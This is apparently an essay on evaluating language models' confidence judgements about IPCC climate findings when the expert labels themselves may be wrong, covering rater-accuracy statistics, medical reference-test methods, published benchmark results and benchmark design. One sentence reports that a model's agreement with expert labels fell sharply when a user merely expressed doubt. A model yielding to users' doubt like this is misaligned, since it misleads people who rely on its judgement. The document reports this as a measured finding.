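Surveying experts individually can show whether writing as a group changes the message. *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300* (Horton, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 106 experts, which repeated one from five years earlier. For low emissions, the experts' "likely" range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.30 to 0.65 m, close to the Fifth Assessment's range of about 0.28 to 0.61 m on the same baseline.

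The experts disagreed sharply with the Fifth Assessment about sea-level rise under high emissions. The top of the report's "likely" range was 0.98 m, and "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The chance of a larger rise is therefore about 17% if the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range, and at most 34% if all of it lies above. The experts put that chance at 45%, which is inconsistent with the report either way.

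Horton and colleagues think recent studies of collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs raised the experts' upper estimates. But the figure in the earlier survey was already 42%, so most of the gap predated those studies. The Sixth Assessment then raised the top of its "likely" range for high emissions by only 6 cm.

An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If half give a 10% chance and the other half 80%, the average is 45%, an estimate none of them gave. A survey can report this split, but authors who must agree on one range will probably settle on one that neither group would have chosen on its own.

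Nobody will know until 2100 who was right, and the answer will also depend on emissions. The survey does show that the experts were less sure than the report that sea level would stay within its range. A language model that shared their view would assign the range lower confidence than the report did, so a label-based test would score it as underconfident. *ClimateX*, in contrast, found mostly overconfidence.

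*A simple climate change model for the concerned public* claims more generally that the IPCC tends to exclude high-end estimates and that some of its scientists privately hold different views from their official ones. Horton and colleagues' results fit this claim for high emissions but not for low ones. Surveys about future warming would be harder to compare with the reports, because an expert who expects 3 °C may be forecasting what governments will do, while each IPCC projection assumes a particular path of emissions.

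### A filter for error or a pull towards the uncontested

The first reason to trust a consensus report is the number of people who check it. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that the assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 review comments, or about 250 per author. One scientist's favourite theory is unlikely to get through that much review unchallenged. The Himalayan date got through, but reviewers had questioned it.

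Consensus also gives the reports authority with governments, which find it harder to dispute a text they have approved. That authority has limits. The United States approved the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming but stated for the record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate talks later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. Political authority gives governments a reason to use a report but isn't evidence that its confidence levels are right.

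In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme describes three conditions under which agreement is a sign of knowledge: the people who agree use the same standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the group is socially diverse. The evidence for human influence on global temperature does well on the second condition. The evidence on West Antarctica in 2007 did badly, because observations and models pointed in different directions. All the IPCC's author teams fall somewhat short on diversity, because many authors come from a few rich countries.

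The case against consensus is that one objection can hold up a sentence. At the Hangzhou meeting, 124 countries took part. If each had a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would object is

0.99¹²⁴ ≈ 29%.

This overstates the problem, because most objections end in a small change of wording and countries often object in groups. But it shows how requiring unanimity can gradually weaken a text even when each delegation is easy to please.

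The rule works against any claim that someone contests, not necessarily the most alarming one. Oil producers object to sentences about fossil fuels. Richer countries object to sentences about their past emissions, and developing countries to sentences about the recent growth in theirs. These disputes don't always make a report milder, although some critics assume they do.

Hulme discusses alternatives, such as publishing minority views or having experts vote. The IPCC's rules already allow governments to dissent on a summary, but they rarely do. Before the Sixth Assessment, chapter teams had guidance to look for the "full range of views", but it didn't explain how. Hulme also cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same data. A different chapter team might likewise have chosen different confidence levels, even without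 government involvement.

When authors or governments leave out claims they can't agree on, the claims that remain have more agreement behind them than the research as a whole. A benchmark built from them will contain too few disputed findings, but it won't penalize a model for believing something the report omits. Omission therefore can't explain why models give published statements more confidence than their labels do. The labels could have been lowered, but the nearest thing to evidence of that is the 34 changes of qualification that Mach and colleagues counted without reporting their direction.

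## How to tell a model's error from an assessment's error

When a model and an expert panel give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Label-based benchmarks count the error against the model. How often that is correct depends on how accurate the model and the panel are.

### Two raters and one right answer

A model and a panel judge the same set of claims, each of which is either true or false. The model is right about a share *m* of them, and the panel about a share *p*. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the panel is equally likely to be wrong whether the model is right or wrong.

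| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | *mp* | *m*(1 − *p*) |
| Model wrong | (1 − *m*)*p* | (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) |

With only two possible answers, the model and the panel agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*).

Suppose a model is right on 95% of a set of true-or-false claims, a panel is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 76% of the claims and both are wrong on 1%, so the model scores 77% when graded against the panel's answers. A program that copied the panel's answers would score 100%, although it would be right only 80% of the time.

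They disagree when exactly one of them is right. To find how often that is the model, divide the cases where only the model is right by all the disagreements:

P(model right | disagreement) = *m*(1 − *p*) / [*m*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*].

When this model disagrees with the assessment, the probability that the model is right is 0.19/0.23, or 83%. For a model that is right 70% of the time, it is 0.14/0.38, or 37%. The probability is above 50% whenever the model's accuracy, *m*, is greater than the assessment's, *p*, so judging a dispute requires knowing which of the two is more accurate in general.

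The agreement score can't tell us that, because many pairs of accuracies produce the same score. All of these give 77%:

| Panel's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 0% |
| 95% | 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 84% | 36% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% |
| 77% | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark that marks every disagreement against the model takes the top row for granted.

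Someone who knew how often the panel was wrong could correct the score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for human checkers who make mistakes. Let *s* be the chance that a checker accepts a right answer, *α* the chance that a checker accepts a wrong one, and *r* the share of answers accepted. The model's true accuracy is then

*θ* = (*r* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*).

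With the 80% panel as the checker, *s* is 0.8 and *α* is 0.2, so a score of 77% becomes (0.77 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 95%. The correction is easy to calculate, but nobody has measured these error rates for IPCC labels.

Unreliable labels also shrink the measured differences between models. Improving a model from 70% to 95% accuracy raises its agreement with a panel that is right 80% of the time from 62% to 77%, but raises its agreement with a panel that is right 60% of the time only from 54% to 59%. If the panel does no better than a coin toss, every model scores 50%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that in fields such as medicine, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random when the reference answers are very uncertain.

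### Shared errors

A model's errors are unlikely to be independent of the IPCC's, because language models learn from many of the same papers that IPCC authors read, and probably from the IPCC's reports too. If a model and a panel are each right on 80% of a set of true-or-false claims, they agree on 68% of the claims if their errors are independent, but on all of them if they make exactly the same mistakes.

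Shared errors also spoil the correction for a panel of known accuracy. Let *c* be the share of claims that both get wrong. If the panel is right 80% of the time and agreement is 77%, the model's accuracy must be

*m* = 0.97 − 2*c*.

In this example, the agreement score and the panel's accuracy stay fixed while *c*, the share of questions that both the model and the panel get wrong, varies. If their errors are independent, *c* is 1%, and the model is right 95% of the time overall and 83% of the time when it disagrees with the panel. If *c* is 10%, those figures fall to 77% and 43%.

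*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a similar calculation for medical tests. In its invented example, the reference test detects half of the people who have a disease, and a new test detects 80% of them. If the tests' errors are independent, comparing the two gives the correct figure of 80%. If the tests tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test seems to detect 96%.

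Adding more models doesn't help much, because their errors overlap as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong together.

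If *n* equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent forecasts. With *ρ* = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2, and a dozen are worth about 1.3. Lacombe and colleagues found that nearly all the models in their 2025 study rated statements above the IPCC's labels. If those models share errors to a similar degree, that result is closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen.

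### How medicine handles imperfect reference tests

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades because many diseases have no perfect test. They often have to compare a new test with an older one that also makes mistakes. Some use a group of doctors as the reference. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviews this practice.

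The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) tells companies to report a new test's "sensitivity" (the share of sick people it detects) only if they compared the test with an accepted reference standard. Without such a standard, they should report "positive percent agreement" with the existing test they used for comparison. Agreement can be poor because the new test is worse than the existing one or because it is better, and the guidance states that there is "no statistical solution" to finding out which.

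The FDA rejects the shortcut of rechecking only disputed cases, which misses errors that both sides share. If a model and a panel are each right on 80 of 100 claims and have 12 errors in common, they agree on 84 claims and disagree on 16, of which each gets eight right. Even a perfect recheck of those 16 would credit the model with 84 + 8 = 92 right answers instead of 80, because it would count the 12 shared errors as correct. Researchers would make the same mistake if they asked new experts to settle only the disputes between a language model and the IPCC. To avoid it, they would also have to recheck a sample of the claims on which the two agreed.

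*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without a perfect one. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations with different disease rates. Each population yields four shares: positive on both tests, positive on only the first, positive on only the second, and negative on both. These add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population. A single population would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

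The method was tried on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. It estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease.

| | Mantoux test | Tine test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Estimated false-negative rate | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| False-negative rate in 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis | 3.0% | 3.3% |

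The estimated false-negative rates were close to those in the confirmed cases, though that check came from the same sanatorium study as half the data.

The method has three main assumptions. The share of people with the disease must differ between the populations, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the two tests' errors must be independent among patients with the same true condition. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests, where independence is harder to defend.

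For a language model and the IPCC, the two populations could be a set of mostly true claims and a set that includes many false ones. But IPCC authors rarely print claims they think are false, so the second set would be hard to find. The error rates probably also differ between subjects, since the IPCC has a better record on temperature than on ice sheets. The model's errors are also unlikely to be independent of the IPCC's, because the model was trained on some of the same literature that IPCC authors read.

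Estimating error rates takes far more data with four confidence labels than with a test that has two possible results. Each rater has 12 error rates, because each of the four correct labels can be mistaken for any of the other three. Two sets of claims would give 30 numbers from which to estimate 30 unknowns, but the 300 test sentences in *ClimateX* are too few to estimate that many.

A third rater is another option. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests on one population supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses the same idea to combine several imperfect labels of the same data. For IPCC findings, the third rater could be a group of scientists who did not work on the report. The raters' errors would still need to be independent, but those scientists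 would have read much of the same research.

People could reasonably disagree about whether such methods are worth using when errors are not independent. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* tested them on simulated data. Wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but they were still much better than estimates that treated an imperfect test as perfect. A simulation in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) is more discouraging. When the link between AI and human errors varied with the conditions, the estimates were off by only about 2.4 percentage points, but the stated margins of error never included the true value.

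Researchers can also include shared errors in the calculation, but they have to guess what form those errors take. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on testing without a perfect reference and reports that different guesses can fit the same data well but give different accuracies. The FDA therefore recommends publishing results under several assumptions. For the model with 77% agreement, the reported accuracies would range from 77% to 95%, depending on how many errors the model is assumed to share with the panel.

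Hui and Walter also wrote that when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct, a computer's diagnoses seem to contain more errors than they really do.

### The direction of the error

If ice loss exceeds a projected range, the claim that ice loss would be large deserved more confidence, and the claim that it would stay within that range deserved less.

In a hypothetical example, a report expects ice loss to raise sea level by 10 mm and gives a 66% chance that the rise will be between 5 and 15 mm. If the distribution is normal, its standard deviation is 5/0.954, or 5.2 mm. But a correct reading of the evidence would have given a best estimate of 14 mm with the same spread.

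| Statement | Probability in the report | Probability the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 mm | 83% | 96% |
| More than 10 mm | 50% | 78% |
| More than 15 mm | 17% | 42% |
| Between 5 and 15 mm | 66% | 53% |
| Less than 10 mm | 50% | 22% |

A model that corrected for the report's error would give the first three statements a higher probability than the report did, and the last two a lower one. A model that tends to assign high probabilities to any statement it is given would rate all five too high.

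Researchers could test the model without waiting for any outcome by asking it about "more than 10 mm" and "less than 10 mm" in separate conversations. The two probabilities should add up to about 100%. If the model gives 80% to both, its high ratings don't come from better knowledge of ice sheets.

The real record is less clear-cut than this example. The ice losses that Slater and colleagues measured were above the IPCC's central estimate but inside its range, so a statement about large losses and a statement about the range would both have proved correct. Researchers would have to sort a benchmark's sentences by type before comparing its results with such a record, and no one has done this for any of the published tests.

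### What the published AI results suggest

Models may rate statements above the IPCC's confidence labels because the models are wrong or because the assessments are too cautious. These two errors should produce different patterns in the ratings.

| | If the models are wrong | If the assessments are too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ratings are too high on many subjects | Ratings are above the labels mainly on alarming findings in fields where reports under-predicted |
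| More capable models | The gap shrinks | The gap stays or grows |
| Other expert bodies | The gap appears for them too | The gap appears only if those bodies are also cautious |

The only published breakdown of *ClimateX* by subject is a rough one from 2023, in which Lacombe and colleagues compared Working Group I's physical science report with the other two reports. The table shows how many steps on the confidence scale the models' ratings were above or below the labels after the models had seen four examples.

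| Model | Working Group I | Working Groups II and III |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| Command-XL | +0.75 | +0.66 |

The two GPT models rated the physical science statements above their labels, and the impacts and mitigation statements close to or below theirs. This partly fits the theory that assessments are cautious, because Brysse and colleagues based it mainly on Working Group I's projections. But Working Group I's report also covers temperature, where the projections have done well, and many of its statements are about the past. Some of these averages may also rest on as few as five sentences per label. A proper test of the theory would need to separate the sentences on ice and sea level from those on temperature, which the dataset's page numbers would make fairly easy.

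*AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) found a clearer gap. GPT models rated impact statements from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report with more confidence than the IPCC did, and the gap grew when Tamang asked them to answer as a climate scientist. Role-playing gives a model no new evidence. It could help the model use what it knows, but it could also make the model sound more certain, and Tamang didn't check the answers against outcomes. The statements were all about impacts, so the results also can't show whether the models overrate reassuring claims in the same way.

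The doctoral thesis on this research, *CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE* (2025), compared the wording of models that gave higher ratings than the IPCC with the wording of one that did not. The higher-rating models used more language about risk and a narrower range of concepts. They may have learned this emphasis from the news. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and ten US and UK news outlets. They found that the news claims tended towards the more severe end of the IPCC's ranges, mostly because the outlets emphasised larger effects and less because they played down uncertainty. News coverage may therefore explain alarming answers better than high confidence ratings.

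The amount by which models exceed the labels doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability. In the 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues, GPT-4o exceeded the labels by more than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded them by less. Gemma 2B, a small model, had an excess of only +0.01, though it scored little differently from a model that always gives the same common label. Llama 3 8B had no excess, while the much larger Llama 3 70B had the largest of all.

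The size of the gap also depends heavily on how researchers ask. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings exceeded the labels by 0.07 when it rated one sentence at a time and by 0.35 when it rated all 300 at once. GPT-3.5 was slightly below the labels in the 2023 study and well above them in the 2025 one. If a change of procedure can move a model's ratings by more than a quarter of a step, researchers can't use differences of that size between models to decide which ratings are correct.

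Even a clear downward trend would be ambiguous, because newer models may simply remember more of the IPCC's labels.

The gap does appear on cancer hazards. Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated the substances that IARC had classified, especially after extended reasoning, which gave it no new evidence. IARC has different experts and rules from the IPCC, and the criticism that the IPCC underestimates ice loss doesn't apply to it, so the simplest explanation is a fault in the model that affects both tests. But about half of the substances are in Group 3, at the bottom of the test's scale, so a model that was only unsure would also seem overconfident. Strict standards of proof could make IARC cautious as well.

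Other experiments show that some of the disagreement comes mostly from the models, not from errors by the IPCC. GPT-4o matched more labels when Lu supplied the report's evidence, so it had probably lacked information that the report's authors had. Koneru and colleagues found that Llama-3's agreement fell from 31.8% to 14.7% when a user merely expressed doubt about the expert label, which makes its ratings poor evidence against an assessment.

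These results suggest that the gap comes mainly from model errors, but the evidence is weak because the tests used models that companies have since replaced, and none checked the models' ratings against what happened. The results also don't rule out that the IPCC was too cautious about a smaller group of findings, such as those on ice sheets.

### Checking against later outcomes

The most direct test is to wait until research settles a set of findings and then check whether the model's ratings or the assessment's were more accurate. Researchers could do this without knowing what probability "medium" stands for, by taking findings that the IPCC rated "medium" and grouping them by the model's rating. If the findings that the model rated "high" turned out to be true more often than those it rated "medium", its disagreement with the IPCC was informative.

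For example, the model rates 50 of 100 such findings "high" and 50 "medium". Later, 45 of the "high" group and 35 of the "medium" group prove true. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 7.7 points,

so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. If both groups came true equally often, the model's higher ratings would have been useless, even if most of those findings were true.

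Small differences in accuracy would take many more findings to detect. If a model is right 85% of the time, a panel is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model should be right in about 59% of their disagreements. Researchers would need about 260 settled disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage, which would require about 900 settled claims. Most projections in the Sixth Assessment won't be settled for decades, and many depend on one another. Statements about the past or about how a process works would be more practical, because new measurements can settle them sooner.

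### Revisions between reports

Researchers could also compare each assessment with the next one. If most revisions go upwards, the earlier reports were probably too cautious.

The IPCC's risk ratings have moved in that direction. Its reports sort the dangers of climate change into five "reasons for concern", such as threats to unique ecosystems and extreme weather. The 2023 Synthesis Report judged that these risks become high or very high at lower levels of warming than the Fifth Assessment had estimated. If the five ratings were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, all five would rise by chance only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). But they share much of the same evidence, so the five increases are closer to one revision than to five separate ones.

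Risk ratings depend on the physical climate, but also on how vulnerable people are, how well they can adapt, and what authors decide to count as "high" risk. New evidence that adaptation has limits might raise the ratings even if every temperature projection was right.

By contrast, the IPCC's rating of a human contribution to stronger hurricanes fell from "more likely than not" in 2007 to "low confidence" in 2012. Brysse and colleagues describe both as weak affirmations of a claim, which plays down the change. The 2007 report appeared soon after two prominent studies from 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina. New and striking results often look weaker once other researchers examine them, so an early rating based on them may have to be lowered.

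In its Sixth Assessment in 2021, the IPCC moved part of the way back. It judged that the proportion of tropical storms reaching the highest categories had likely increased over four decades, and it had medium confidence that natural variability alone could not explain such changes. The IPCC would therefore seem too bold in 2007 when compared with 2012, but too cautious in 2012 when compared with 2021.

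Single examples can therefore support either side, so a fair test would follow every finding that two reports share. It would also have to treat confidence levels differently from probabilities. A general rise from "medium" to "high" confidence might only reflect the growth in research, so it would not be a sign of earlier caution. A much better sign would be a faster rise in ratings for alarming findings than for reassuring ones with a similar growth in evidence.

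The comparison would also need to include dropped findings. Authors may leave out a claim that later research contradicted, so comparing only the claims they kept would make the older report look too cautious.

### Models trained on older text

Researchers can't fairly include a current model in these tests of old reports, because its training text probably describes the outcomes. They could instead train a model only on text from before a chosen date. If that text ended in early 2013, it would include most of the research behind the Fifth Assessment's physical science report but not the report's labels. The model could not copy the labels, and researchers could now check both its ratings and the labels against more than a decade of measurements.

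GPT-3.5's training data ended before the Sixth Assessment's reports on impacts and mitigation came out, and its confidence ratings for them were slightly below the IPCC's. This only compares the model with the IPCC's labels, but it doesn't support the idea that a model without access to a report will rate the science as more certain than the report's authors do.

The choice of training cutoff could decide the result. A forecast that Arctic sea ice would shrink faster than the IPCC's models projected might look accurate if the AI model's training text ended in 2006, but not if it ended in 2012. Testing with both cutoffs would avoid rewarding a model that always expects the worst.

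Later information can also get into old text, for instance when someone updates a web page without changing its date. Such problems can be common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* kept only 414 of its 568 forecasting questions in the clean set after a check for leaked answers.

A model trained on older text would have less training data and might be much weaker than current models. Researchers should first test it on questions that scientists had already settled by its cutoff date. If it did badly on those, researchers could infer little from its failure to beat the IPCC about what a stronger model could do with the same evidence.

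## Designing benchmarks when the reference may be wrong

The designers of a benchmark should first decide whether to test how accurately a model reports what a consensus report says or how well it predicts what will happen. A journalist who uses a chatbot to look up what the IPCC concluded needs the printed confidence level, even if the IPCC got it wrong. A coastal planner needs to know how sea level will change, so an answer that is right for the journalist can be wrong for the planner.

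| Purpose | Question for the model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an assessment | What confidence level did this report give the finding? | The printed label |
| Judging the evidence | How strong is the evidence for the finding? | Ratings from several independent experts |
| Forecasting | How likely is the finding to be true? | The outcome, or what later research established |

The printed label is a perfect reference for testing whether a model can report which label a finding received. It is one author team's well-informed opinion when the task is to judge the evidence. It can't serve as a reference for forecasting until someone measures how often findings with each label prove true. *ClimateX* tests reporting, but people treat its results as measures of judgment and forecasting.

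### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. OpenAI doesn't tell its models simply to follow official bodies either.

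OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, is closer to the expert consensus. For factual questions, it asks for information from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". Where views differ, models should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. A model that did this would end up near the IPCC's position on most climate questions, because of the evidence rather than the IPCC's official status. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to this preference for well-supported positions.

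So a model that copied every IPCC label might not be doing what either company wants. But a model that is allowed to disagree with experts for good reason may still do so without one. Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

OpenAI also tells its models not to express uncertainty as percentages unless someone asks. Inferring probabilities from a model's ordinary wording would require guessing what probability "I think" or "it might be" implies, so benchmark prompts should request a number.

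### Asking the questions separately

A benchmark should have separate questions for what a report concluded and how likely the finding is to be true. For example, the 2007 chapter containing the Himalayan glacier error described the likelihood that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". A model could correctly report that rating and still put the real chance near zero. A test with only one question would have to mark one of these answers wrong.

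Separate questions about the IPCC's rating and the model's own estimate also help to explain a disagreement. If a model correctly reports that the IPCC rated a finding "medium" but gives it a 90% chance of being true, it has departed from the report or is using a different scale. If it reports the rating as "high", it may just have the rating wrong.

Ambiguous test questions can make a model seem wrong when it isn't. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audit six physics benchmarks and describe a problem that asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying how to define the spins. Two standard definitions gave answers that differed by a factor of four. "What is the confidence level?" is similarly ambiguous unless the designers explain whether they mean the strength of the evidence or the chance that the claim is true. Rewording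 the prompt may not reveal the problem. Lacombe and colleagues found that their results barely changed with different wordings, but they didn't report a separate test of how likely models thought the statements were to be true.

Asking more questions makes a benchmark more expensive to run, and one answer can influence the next. A model that has just recalled "medium" may give a probability to match. Designers can prevent this influence by asking each question in a new conversation, though the model may still recall the report unprompted.

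### Scoring probabilities on settled claims

Once research has settled a claim, designers can use the Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts. If a model gives a claim the probability *p*, its score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower scores are better. A model that gives 80% to a claim that proves true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the claim proves false, it scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A model that always gives 50% scores 0.25 on everything.

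To compare models, designers average the scores over many claims. Earlier, Model A gave every finding rated "medium" a 60% chance of being true, and Model B gave each of them 85%. Label agreement favoured Model A whatever happened, but the Brier score depends on the outcomes:

| | Average if 85 of 100 findings prove true | Average if 60 of 100 prove true |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.13 | 0.30 |

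The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a model can't expect to improve its score by giving a probability other than the one it believes. Suppose the true chance is *q*. The expected score is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the best choice is *p* = *q*. Some natural-looking alternatives lack this property. Using the plain distance between *p* and *o*, for example, would reward overconfidence. If a model estimated that a claim had a 70% chance, its expected penalty would be 0.42 for giving 70% but only 0.30 for giving 100%.

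The Brier score also ranks models' answers in the same order as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, if no answer counts as a probability of 50%. Both put a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The main drawback is the shortage of settled claims. Those that settle quickly also tend to be unusually short-term and easy to measure. A current model may have learned the outcomes in training, so designers would need either questions about the future or models trained only on older text. Forecasting benchmarks use future events and record the model's probability before anyone knows the result. For a climate version, designers could ask each spring about the coming September's Arctic sea ice minimum. They would have results within months, but a model could predict September ice well and still be badly wrong about 2100.

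Before seeing any answers, someone also has to write down exactly what would make each claim true. "Sea level rise will accelerate" could be true in one dataset and unproven in another.

### Dates and old labels

Every benchmark label should include the name of its report, the year, and the cutoff date for research the authors could consider. Without these, nobody can tell whether a model's answer differs from the label because it interprets the same evidence differently or because it draws on a study the authors never saw.

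Designers should also keep the labels that the IPCC has replaced. A benchmark with only the 2012 rating of the human influence on tropical storms would not show that the IPCC had expressed more confidence in 2007 and moved partway back toward that position in 2021. With all three ratings, researchers could check whether a model's answers reflect the changes or match only one report. Designers could also keep withdrawn claims, such as the Himalayan date, if they clearly mark them as withdrawn.

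Matching findings between reports takes expert work, because authors rarely repeat a sentence exactly. They narrow the claim, change the region or switch from a likelihood term to a confidence level, and an expert has to decide whether it is still the same finding. A benchmark built only from easy matches will include too many findings that hardly changed.

### Access to the report

A model that can search the web can look up IPCC labels instead of judging the evidence. That is fine if the benchmark tests reporting, and banning searches would make that test less realistic. For the other two purposes, designers should either block the report and copies of its labels, or record which pages the model opened and separately score answers given after it opened a page with the labels.

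Blocking web access doesn't remove what a model has memorised. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. Many of the problems required formulas from research papers, so Chandra and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised much of the literature. They ran each test only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but the high scores without search are hard to explain without memorisation.

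Search even caused some mistakes. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper although the question specified different data. It didn't make this mistake without search. On another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used a paper's formulas for five dimensions when the problem had four. In a climate test, a model could similarly copy the label from a sentence that resembles the right one but concerns a different region or emissions scenario. A log of the pages the model opened would help researchers recognise this.

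The physicists kept their answers private. A benchmark can't do that with labels the IPCC has already published, but it could keep new expert ratings private, though these might still leak. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, and Chandra and colleagues couldn't rule out that this exposed the answers.

### Measuring how much experts disagree

A single label doesn't show whether nearly all experts would have chosen it or only slightly more than half. To find out, benchmark designers can ask several scientists who didn't work on the report to rate each finding without seeing the label or one another's answers.

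Several experts should rate the same item. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, tested eleven models on life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. The field has no clear ground truth, and published estimates of emissions from bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. Seventeen practitioners wrote 168 reviews of 168 answers, only about one per answer, and judged 37% of the answers to contain inaccurate or misleading information.

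Because each answer had only one review, nobody can tell how many of those judgements a second practitioner would have shared. Donaldson and colleagues checked whether some reviewers were consistently harsher than others and found no such pattern, but two equally strict reviewers can still disagree about which answers are wrong. The researchers wrote that benchmarks need to capture expert disagreement. With the same 168 reviews, they could have had three practitioners assess each of 56 answers, though they would have covered fewer models or tasks.

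With several ratings, the ranked probability score that Koneru and colleagues used can compare a model with the whole group. Suppose ten experts rate the evidence for a finding, and one chooses "low", four "medium", four "high" and one "very high". The share who chose "low" is 0.1, "medium" or lower is 0.5, and "high" or lower is 0.9. In the formula, these three numbers replace the 0s and 1s that stand for a single label.

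| Model's answer | Penalty against "medium" alone | Penalty against the ten experts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1.07 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.27 |
| High | 1 | 0.27 |
| Very high | 2 | 1.07 |

A model that answers "high" seems to have made a clear error when scored against the printed label, but it does exactly as well as a model that answers "medium" when scored against the ten experts. A model that divides its probability between the two answers could do better than either.

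The method would take 500 hours of expert time if ten experts spent ten minutes on each of the 300 *ClimateX* test sentences. Using five experts would halve that but make the results less precise. If opinion among all suitable experts were evenly split, the share of a five-person panel on one side would have a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 16 for a panel of ten. Even a larger panel can't correct an error that the whole field shares.

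### Errors by topic and direction

Most published tests combine all topics into one average bias. If a model rates findings about ice half a step above the reference and findings about crops half a step below it, its average bias could be zero. Researchers should report the signed error (the model's rating minus the reference) separately for each topic, and separately for alarming and reassuring claims.

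Small groups limit what such a breakdown can show. If designers divide 300 sentences into ten topics and two directions, each group has 15. Suppose the individual errors in a group have a standard deviation of one step. The standard error of the group's average is then

1/√15 ≈ 0.26 steps,

which is about as large as many of the biases in the *ClimateX* studies. With all 8,094 sentences, each group would have about 400, and the standard error would fall to 0.05. Researchers should also choose the groups in advance. Among 20 groups, about one would show a "significant" bias by chance alone at the usual 5% level.

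### Sending disagreements to experts

When a strong model confidently disagrees with the reference, designers should ask experts to recheck both. Chandra and colleagues did this with their physics problems. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the corrections, the model's answer was right in each of these cases.

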